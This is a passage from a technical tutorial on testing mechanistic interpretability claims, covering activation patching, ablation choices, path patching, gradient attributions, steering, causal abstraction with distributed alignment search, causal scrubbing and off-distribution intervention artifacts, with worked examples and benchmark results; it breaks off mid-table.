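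Miller and colleagues show that the choice of intervention can change the result, using a tiny transformer whose weights come directly from a known program, so its true circuit is known. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection in the model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero breaks the program, but resampling has no effect because it replaces the position information with an identical copy. An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the true circuit when testing search methods based on resampling, so the methods appeared to miss it. When Miller and colleagues excluded the connection from the true circuit, all three methods scored perfectly.

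The same sensitivity affects the best-known circuit in the field. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit for naming the indirect object was 87% faithful, meaning that it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replaced everything else with averages. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

- Removing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and the median went well above 100% when they followed the circuit's own token positions.
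- Resampling instead of averaging lowered it.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit called for it, also lowered it.

The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0 (again, invented numbers). Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 98%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Miller and colleagues found real prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit with a good average may still match the model poorly on individual sentences. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also reports scores far from 100%, with one circuit's logit difference at 3.48 times the full model's and another's at only 0.07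 times.

### When the replacement value decides the verdict

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, ran into this problem with a more capable model. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, twelve labeled sentences and then a new sentence to label. The labels were made up, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones. They propose that the model uses the prompt as a small lookup table. Attention heads in the middle layers store each sentence's class at the position of its label. About 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers then compare the new sentence's class with the stored ones and copy out the matching label. Another group of heads, the "brakes", suppresses the most recent label.

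To test whether these heads were enough, Gao and Gao kept them and the late MLP blocks at the final token position and replaced the output of every other head there. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 1 means the right label is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one. The table gives the results for prompts with rare words as labels, where the intact model's margin was about 1.1.

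| Replacement for the other heads | Heads kept | Margin with the named heads | With random heads | With no heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over natural text | 67 | −0.79 | −0.83 | −0.82 |
| Outputs from a similar prompt | 79 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Outputs from a similar prompt | 189 | 2.40 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

When averages over natural text replace the other heads' outputs, the test can't distinguish a good circuit from an empty one. The circuit appears to fail completely, but keeping random heads, or none, gives nearly the same result. These averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' own outputs than averages over the task's prompts were. Gao and Gao used them to replace the outputs of about a thousand heads at once, which probably gave the final layers inputs unlike any they normally receive.

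With outputs from similar prompts, the named heads scored clearly higher than both controls. The comparison is imperfect because Gao and Gao had by then searched for components they had missed and added 12 heads. Even so, the controls show that the low score with natural text provides little information about the named heads.

The 189-head circuit in the last row also doesn't match the intact model exactly. Its margin is more than twice as large because the heads it leaves out reduce the margin on balance. This would count as a success if we checked only whether the circuit favours the right label, but as an error if we measured KL divergence.

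A faithfulness score also depends on which prompts count as "similar". Gao and Gao at first took replacement outputs from the next prompt in their file. In one set of prompts, the next prompt had the same sentences with a different pair of labels in the same arrangement, so the replacements helped the model find the answer. The 79-head circuit seemed to beat the intact model by 0.49 on labels such as "foo" and "bar". After they corrected the error, it fell 0.28 short. Reports of a faithfulness score should therefore describe the replacement prompts exactly and include control scores that use the same replacements.

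### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects every later component that uses the changed activation, while path patching restricts the change to one route. In Wang and colleagues' version, the researcher replaces a head's output only in the input to a chosen target, and keeps the attention heads between the two at their original values. Everything after the target then runs as usual.

Patching a single route between components can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, head A affects the answer only by passing information to head B. In the other, A affects the answer directly, and B uses A's output to strengthen or weaken that effect. Changing all of A's output alters the answer in both arrangements, but changing it only along the direct route to the answer has an effect only in the second.

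Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace their circuit backwards. They found the name movers by looking for heads that affect the logits directly. They then found four heads that change the name movers' queries, and finally the heads that supply those four with information.

Gao and Gao used a related method to trace where the readers' output goes. They changed one example sentence so that it belonged to the other class, which reduced the margin by 1.80. Patching only the outputs of twenty readers from the changed prompt reduced the margin by 1.08, or 60% as much. When they also kept the inputs to the attention heads in the last six layers at their original values, the reduction shrank to 0.81. It shrank to 0.39 when they fixed the inputs to the MLP blocks in those layers as well. About a quarter of the readers' effect therefore passes through later attention heads, about 40% through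 later MLP blocks, and the rest goes straight to the logits.

Path patching is also the right test for a claim about connections. Many studies find a set of connections but test it by keeping every outgoing connection of the components involved. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points on a simple copying task. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops path patching into a general way to state which routes matter. But the number of complete routes through a model grows exponentially with the number of layers, so nobody can test them all in a large model.

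### Gradient approximations

Even ordinary patching takes a lot of compute in a large model. Qwen3-4B has 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, and its MLP blocks contain about 350,000 neurons. Patching each neuron on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take about 350 million runs.

Estimating the effect with a gradient takes less compute. The gradient measures how fast the outcome changes when an activation changes slightly, and one backward pass computes it for every activation. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations estimates the effect of the full swap. This is called attribution patching, or edge attribution patching (EAP) when applied to connections. According to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

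The estimate assumes that the outcome changes at a constant rate. If a head already directs nearly all its attention to one name, a small change to its input has almost no effect, even though a full swap would move the attention elsewhere. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes this problem, called saturation, as the reason to use integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The resulting method, EAP-IG, gives the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ the score

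$$\left(a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{v} L\!\left(x^{\text{corrupted}} + \tfrac{k}{m}\left(x^{\text{clean}} - x^{\text{corrupted}}\right)\right)$$

Here $a_u$ is the output of $u$, $x$ is the prompt as a list of token vectors, $L$ is the outcome measure and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. With $m = 1$, the formula reduces to plain EAP. A larger $m$ takes more compute, because each of the $m$ points requires its own forward and backward pass.

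Relevance patching avoids the extra passes. It keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses a set of rules to divide the output's value, layer by layer, among the components that produced it. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) tested it on the indirect-object task. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, its scores had a correlation of 0.956 with real activation patching, compared with 0.006 for plain attribution patching.

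Neither method is a safe substitute for patching. Li and Subramani applied both to six tasks in five models, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, the components that both methods selected made up only 23% of all those that either selected. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on the same measure, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG had the best average score on MIB, a 2025 benchmark of methods for finding circuits. But *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that circuits from real patching were sometimes more faithful than those from either EAP or EAP-IG. The approximations are most useful for shortlisting components to patch.

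### Steering along a direction

Steering means adding a direction to an activation. It doesn't require a second prompt during the test, so it is convenient for open-ended text. The strength is hard to choose because a small addition may do nothing, while a large one can produce the intended change by damaging the text.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues measured the trade-off between an intervention's success and the coherence of the resulting text. They used interventions to try to make four models, the largest with eight billion parameters, write about topics such as coffee, chess and snow. Their 210 prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", left room for any of these topics. They recorded how often the topic appeared and had a language model rate the text's coherence. Success varied widely between topics and models, and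 interventions often made the text less coherent. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. They report that AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, produced similar results.

That is a serious weakness for controlling a model. It matters less for testing a causal claim, because prompting can't show whether the model uses a particular direction. The intervention still needs a realistic strength. Gao and Gao studied a direction that indicates whether any label in the prompt has appeared twice, which the model seems to use as a signal to start looking up labels. To set the strength, they measured how far apart two kinds of prompt lie along this direction and added exactly that distance.

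On prompts with no repeated labels, adding this direction increased the margin by 1.75, 0.95 and 1.11 in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the increase was only 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero, but doubling the strength raised the increase to 0.78. A random direction of the same length never increased the margin. In a separate test of a tiny model they had trained, Gao and Gao first added directions at a fixed strength several times larger than the natural distance. At that strength, even random directions left the model unable to choose the right label.

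An intervention's effect depends on where it is applied as well as its strength. Gao and Gao took the direction that marks a sentence's class in SmolLM3, another open model, and added it to the label tokens. Adding it at a single layer improved the margin by 0.37, but doubling the strength reduced the gain to 0.20. Spreading the original strength over four layers improved the margin by 0.56, and doubling it raised the gain to 0.69. So when steering at one layer fails, as Xun's did, the model may still use the direction but build up the information over several layers.

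### Costs and order of work

The table compares the costs for one pair of prompts, where a run is one forward pass.

| Intervention | Cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Two runs, plus one for each component and direction of the swap | Two matched prompts differ only in the information of interest |
| Zero ablation | One run per component | The claim covers everything the component contributes, including constants |
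| Mean ablation | Runs to compute the averages, then one per component | The claim takes the format of the task for granted |
| Resampling | One extra run for each replacement prompt, then one per component | The replacement should be an activation the model can produce |
| Path patching | At least one run per connection | The claim says which component uses the information |
| EAP-IG | Two runs, plus $m$ forward and backward passes for all connections together | There are too many connections to patch, and saturation is likely |
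| Relevance patching | Two runs and one backward pass for all components together | There are too many components to patch, and EAP-IG costs too much |
| Steering | One run per strength, plus the cost of finding the direction | The claim is about a direction, or no matched prompt exists |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to individual heads and finally to paths. For exploration, they prefer prompts that differ in a single detail. To confirm a complete circuit, they change everything the hypothesis mentions, noise all components outside the circuit at once, and check that the model still shows the behaviour.

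## Test a proposed computation step by step

Noising everything outside a circuit can show that the circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, but not what its parts compute. Researchers could agree on the components and still disagree about whether one holds a running total, a carried digit or a copy of the finished answer.

Causal abstraction turns that disagreement into testable predictions. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a small causal model, with a few variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. The researcher then assigns each variable to a place in the network and makes the same change in both the algorithm and the network. If the assignment is right, the two outputs should match.

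### Adding three numbers

An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers correctly and has three hidden neurons, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third:

$$S = x_1 + x_2, \qquad w = x_3, \qquad \text{output} = S + w$$

Suppose $L_3$ holds $S$ and $L_1$ holds $w$. To test this, the researcher picks a base input, [1, 3, 5], and a source input, [4, 5, 6]. The base gives $S = 4$ and an output of 9, while the source gives $S = 9$ and an output of 15. Replacing the base's $S$ with the source's changes the algorithm's output to 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then runs the network on the base, overwrites $L_3$ with its value from the source, and checks whether the network also outputs 14. This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a specific predicted output.

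The prediction is useful because other hypotheses about $L_3$ lead to different numbers.

| What $L_3$ holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The third number | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| The complete answer | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

One match could be luck. In the strict sense, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network only if the two agree for every input and every swap:

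$$\tau\big(N_{L \leftarrow \ell}(x)\big) = A_{\tau(L \leftarrow \ell)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, $L \leftarrow \ell$ sets part of the network to the value $\ell$, and $\tau$ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables. Changing the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

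Even perfect agreement would not show that $L_3$ stores the sum of the first two numbers. The swap would still produce 14 if $L_3$ were a group of neurons that stored the two numbers separately and a later layer added them.

### Distributed alignment search

A variable in a trained network rarely has neurons to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons mix the inputs:

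$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying the first input from the source should change the output to "true". But copying $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false" and the hypothesis appears to fail. Rotating the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ by 20 degrees recovers the two inputs as separate coordinates. Copying the first of those coordinates from the source and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, so the output changes to "true".

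Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation for a large network. The researcher chooses a layer and a token position, where the activation $h$ has length $d$, and decides how many dimensions, $k$, the variable should occupy. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the activation without stretching it. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with ones in the first $k$ places and zeros elsewhere. The swap is

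$$h_{\text{new}} = Q^{\top}\big[(I - D)\,Q\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

The researcher rotates both activations, takes $k$ coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. When $k = d$, this amounts to ordinary patching of the whole vector. To swap two variables at once, the researcher gives each variable its own block of coordinates and its own source.

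To train $Q$, the researcher runs the algorithm on many pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$, swaps the variable each time, and records the output $y^{*}_{b,s}$. Gradient descent then adjusts $Q$ so that the network gives the same outputs after its own swap:

$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p\big(y^{*}_{b,s} \mid b,\; h \leftarrow h_{\text{new}}\big)$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the network's weights fixed. Its training labels come from the hypothesis, so it searches for the subspace that makes the hypothesis look most accurate. This makes DAS a powerful search tool, but it also makes a low training loss weak evidence for the hypothesis.

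The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of $n$ swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{\text{swap}}(b,s) = A_{\text{swap}}(b,s)\big]$$

In the original method, researchers had to try several values of $k$. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation.

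### What a score of 0.9 means

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a network that compares two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) is true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the task perfectly. The table gives the IIA for three algorithms that would each solve the task, with eight dimensions available for each variable.

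| What the algorithm stores on the way | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The 0.90 means that the network gave the same answer as the algorithm after 90% of the swaps. There are only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.5, and 0.90 is 80% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. The baseline can be higher than 0.5. If 80% of the swaps in a test shouldn't change the output, a swap that does nothing scores at least 0.8.

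When an algorithm scores 0.9, the failures might be scattered at random, or they might all involve one kind of input on which the network computes the answer differently. Researchers can tell which only by scoring different kinds of swap separately. The score doesn't mean that the algorithm explains 90% of the network, or that the network follows it on 90% of inputs.

The score doesn't identify a single algorithm either. For a network with 32 neurons per layer, the hypothesis that it stores both matches and the hypothesis that it stores only the left match each scored 0.99. Both can be true, because the second is a less detailed version of the first. These scores are also somewhat inflated, since they are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs. Later work such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) measures IIA on held-out pairs.

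A variable can be mislabeled even when its score is perfect. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues used a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Their algorithm had one variable for whether the changed word implies its replacement, as "taxi" implies "car", and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. At layer 9, with 256 dimensions per variable, the IIA was 1.00.

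They then trained a second rotation inside the "implies" subspace to look for the identities of the two words, and it scored 0.98. The subspace apparently stored the two words separately, before the model had computed whether one implies the other. The same check on the object-matching network scored 0.51, so that network seems to store whether the objects match.

### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, the researcher gives a variable a new value and predicts how the output will change. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the researcher instead keeps the value of every variable in the hypothesis, replaces everything else, and predicts that the model's behaviour will stay the same.

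In the addition network, the base [1, 3, 5] has $S = 4$ and $w = 5$. The researcher could take $L_3$ from [2, 2, 8], where the first two numbers also add up to 4, and $L_1$ from [7, 6, 5], where the third number is also 5. If the hypothesis gives $L_2$ no role, its value can come from any input. The output should still be 9. If $L_3$ also carried some information about the third number, the 8 would probably make the output wrong.

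For a larger network, the researcher works backwards from the output and resamples every connection, including those inside the supposed circuit. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that connections outside the circuit receive activations from random inputs, while those inside it receive activations from inputs that give the receiving variable the same value. The researcher then compares the model's loss before and after resampling. Little change supports the hypothesis, while a large rise means the hypothesis left out or misdescribed something the model depends on.

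Scrubbing detects omissions in a hypothesis but not unnecessary detail. A hypothesis that treats every number in the input as relevant everywhere leaves nothing to resample, so it passes without explaining anything. Complicated hypotheses also take a lot of compute to scrub, because every route needs its own partial run.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, compares three ways to test a hypothesis and ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest and scrubbing as the most permissive. Scrubbing is still demanding compared with everyday practice. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation and reports that they are not fully faithful under scrubbing. In early results, even one of scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to meet than mean ablation.

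### Comparing methods on the same tasks

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of locating variables and circuits in four open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, using fixed pairs of prompts for each task. The tests of methods for locating variables used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so those scores provide no evidence about how its errors arise.

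One task tests whether a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. For the base 17 + 25, the units sum to more than nine, so the algorithm carries a one and outputs 42. For the source 30 + 47, it carries nothing. If the model uses this algorithm, replacing the base's carry with the source's should make it answer 32.

In the multiple-choice task, the hypothesis is that the model works out the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base has options A to D and the fourth is right, while the source has options P to S and the second is right. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, while swapping in its finished answer should produce Q.

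The table shows IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The "mask" methods learn which of a given set of coordinates to swap.

| What the method swaps | Position of the right option | Continent of a city | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned by DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over single dimensions of the activation | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
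| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| The whole vector | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS had an advantage because it was the only method that could fit its directions to the algorithm. More surprisingly, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the activation's own dimensions.

Swapping the whole vector reached 100% at its best layer when the target was the finished answer. This isn't evidence of a two-step process, because a late activation already contains the answer. The position is the more informative variable because a swap has to transfer it without also transferring the letter.

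The results for the carried digit are weak. Half of the test pairs were random, and the carry didn't change in about half of those. In the other half of the test, the swap should always have changed the answer. A swap that did nothing would therefore score about 25%, and DAS reached only 65% at its best layer. The low score could mean that Llama doesn't use a carry variable, or that it stores one in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

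To compare circuits, Mueller and colleagues avoided choosing one circuit size. They kept a share $k$ of the model's connections, from 0.1% to 100%, and measured the faithfulness $f$ at ten sizes. Their main score is the average distance from the full model:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

The best possible score is zero. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, while circuits found by a version of EAP-IG scored between 0.00 and 0.22. A second score, the circuit performance ratio, uses the area under $f$ itself, so it is higher for circuits that strengthen the right answer, even when they do so more than the full model.

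Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check which connections each method found. The best version of EAP-IG had an AUROC of 0.81. Patching every connection individually measures each effect exactly, but its AUROC was only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. They used fewer examples for this slow method, but they also point out that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

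### The BlackboxNLP shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the importance scores from several existing methods. For naming the indirect object in GPT-2 small, this raised the performance ratio from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43.

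Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect switched between positive and negative when they resampled the data. This method's distance scores were 0.08 or lower on every task except multiple choice in Llama, where it scored 0.45 and EAP-IG scored 0.14. A third team's method, which evaluates complete routes, scored 0.02 for naming the indirect object in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. A method's success on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict its success on another.

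Only one team entered the competition to locate variables. It added nonlinear steps to DAS training in two versions, a simple one and one with a small extra network. The table gives average IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Variable | DAS | Simple nonlinear version | Version with an extra network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
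| Position of the right option | 77 | not entered | 81 |
| Carried digit | 54 | 53 | not entered |

The gains are large for the facts about cities, but Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method might learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. The two versions performed about equally, which suggests that the extra network's flexibility was not the main source of the gains.

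### A flexible map can fit almost any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when any invertible function $\phi$ can take its place:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,\phi(h_{\text{base}}) + D\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})\big]$$

They proved that some $\phi$ then aligns any algorithm for the task perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

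- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- The activations at every layer still identify the input uniquely.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to represent the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The swap combines coordinates from two inputs, which usually creates a point that no single input produces. An arbitrary $\phi^{-1}$ can send that point to any activation, including one that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The map then works like a lookup table. For the addition network, one map would produce 14, matching the hypothesis that the network adds the first two numbers first. Another map would produce 12, matching the hypothesis that it adds the last two first, so both hypotheses would score 100%.

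The theorem guarantees only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. On the object-matching task, a rotation gave much lower scores in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. A ten-layer invertible network gave nearly perfect scores in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. The most complex map scored above 80% even in an untrained network. Scores for one hypothesis, that the network stores the first object, stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists.

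They repeated the test on Pythia language models, asking them to name the indirect object. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training began. A rotation approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's ability to do the task.

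These results show that IIA alone can't establish that a network uses an algorithm. The score depends on both the network and the map, and a powerful map can account for much of a high score.

### Restricted maps, new inputs and generalisation

One reply is to allow only rotations. The usual argument is that later parts of the network can easily read information in linear form. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, add that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do store information nonlinearly. But a rotation would miss a nonlinearly stored variable if one existed. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map with a lower score and a complex one with a higher score.

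A search limited to rotations can also exploit accidental structure. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on random networks, it failed on small ones, but the IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because a larger space contains more of this structure. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful control even for linear maps.

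Testing on held-out data helps only if the new data differ from the training data in ways that shouldn't affect the proposed variable. The nearly perfect scores for untrained Pythia models came from held-out sentences, but when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the IIA was low. The order of the names doesn't depend on who the people are, so a map that had captured that variable should also have worked on new names. The low IIA suggests that the map relied on the particular names used in training.

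Geiger, Harding and Icard go further and make generalisation the main criterion for a good explanation. They compare the theorem to an old philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some map can align with it, since the map lets a researcher control the outputs, but they deny that every such alignment explains much.

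An explanation should also predict how the model behaves on inputs that weren't used to find it. For example, if a model checks whether a price lies between two numbers, it should do so in Turkish lira as well as Canadian dollars. If it fails in one currency, that description of its computation is too broad. There is some evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict which variants of a task a model will get right.

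It is still uncertain whether the nonlinear maps in the shared task meet this criterion. The benchmark's private test for naming the indirect object uses names and objects that are missing from the public data, and the maps of Sutter and colleagues failed under that kind of change. The team that used nonlinear methods didn't enter the indirect object task.

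## Rule out effects created by the intervention itself

A swap can create an activation that no text would produce, so a changed answer may show how the model handles strange activations rather than how it normally works. Interventions can also mislead by opening a pathway that is usually inactive, or by causing other components to compensate for the one the researcher removed. A search for an effective intervention may succeed even in a network that has learned nothing.

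### Activations that no text produces

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use simple geometry to show why swaps produce activations outside the natural range. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point. The combined point lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge of the disc. With enough swaps, some combined points will fall outside almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

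In practice, Grant and colleagues found that mean-difference patching (adding the difference between two classes' average activations), sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS all moved activations away from the natural distribution, even when the model's answers changed as intended. They also note that some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the shift $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then

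$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and nothing later in the model can change. Such shifts make up the null space of $W$. A shift can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a value and the swap changes only its size. But this depends on the claim. A shift in the null space doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it could invalidate one about what each neuron contributes to that output.

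Harmful shifts activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that adds up three units and assigns an input to class A if the total is positive. Each class has two kinds of input. The researcher tries to turn each class B activation into a class A activation by adding the mean difference between the classes.

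| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, plus the mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, plus the mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. A test that checked only the output would miss this and confirm the hypothesis. When Grant and colleagues moved the patched activation to the nearest point between the natural class A activations, unit 3 switched off and the network no longer chose class A.

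A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network with a third class, C, the answer also depends on a context value. The network classifies the first patched activation as A when this value is below 0.75 and as C when it is above 0.75. Without the patch, the network would not output C at any value below 1. A test that used only context values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

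The remedy Grant and colleagues propose is to penalise unnatural activations while training the alignment. For each swap, they find natural inputs that already have the values the variables should have after the swap. They average the activations from these inputs to get a target, $h_{\text{CL}}$ (for "counterfactual latent"), and add a term to the usual DAS loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})\right)$$

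Here $\hat h$ is the activation after the swap. In a seven-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small $\varepsilon$ brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without reducing IIA. On an artificial task, Grant and colleagues trained the alignment on a version of the new term alone. The gap between swapped and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, IIA stayed above 0.99, and the alignment transferred better to classes it had not seen. However, the penalty only lowers the risk, because it reduces harmless shifts as well as harmful ones, and even a small shift can activate a hidden pathway.

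Researchers can also measure how unusual a patched activation $a$ is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of natural activations. By default it flags patches with $D > 2$, and it labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs. This label is only a reason to investigate, because a patch that transfers real information also has a large effect. The threshold needs care too. For normally distributed activations with $d$ dimensions, a typical value of $D$ is about $\sqrt{d}$, so it is safer to compare a patch with natural activations that the researcher didn't use to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

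Another check is to apply the patch somewhere it causes a similar shift but shouldn't have the same effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared patches at two neighbouring tokens in layer 25 of Google's open model Gemma 3. Before patching, the activations at both tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with their clean values. Patching one token restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next restored none. A general disturbance could explain this difference only if the model were much more sensitive at one token than at the other.

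Steering has the same problem when natural activations lie along a curve, because pushing them in a straight line moves them off it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that steering along the curve kept the model's predictions much closer to the intended distribution than steering in a straight line did.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

The mean difference in Grant and colleagues' network activated an unused unit by accident. DAS searches for whichever direction changes the output, so it can find such pathways systematically. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call the result an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

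Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first records which of two names came first in a sentence, as 1 or −1, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, and the model would switch its answer if this coordinate rose to 1, but it is 0 on every real prompt. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches from a source at (1, 0) into a base at (−1, 0).

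| What the researcher copies from the source | Patched activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | Unchanged |
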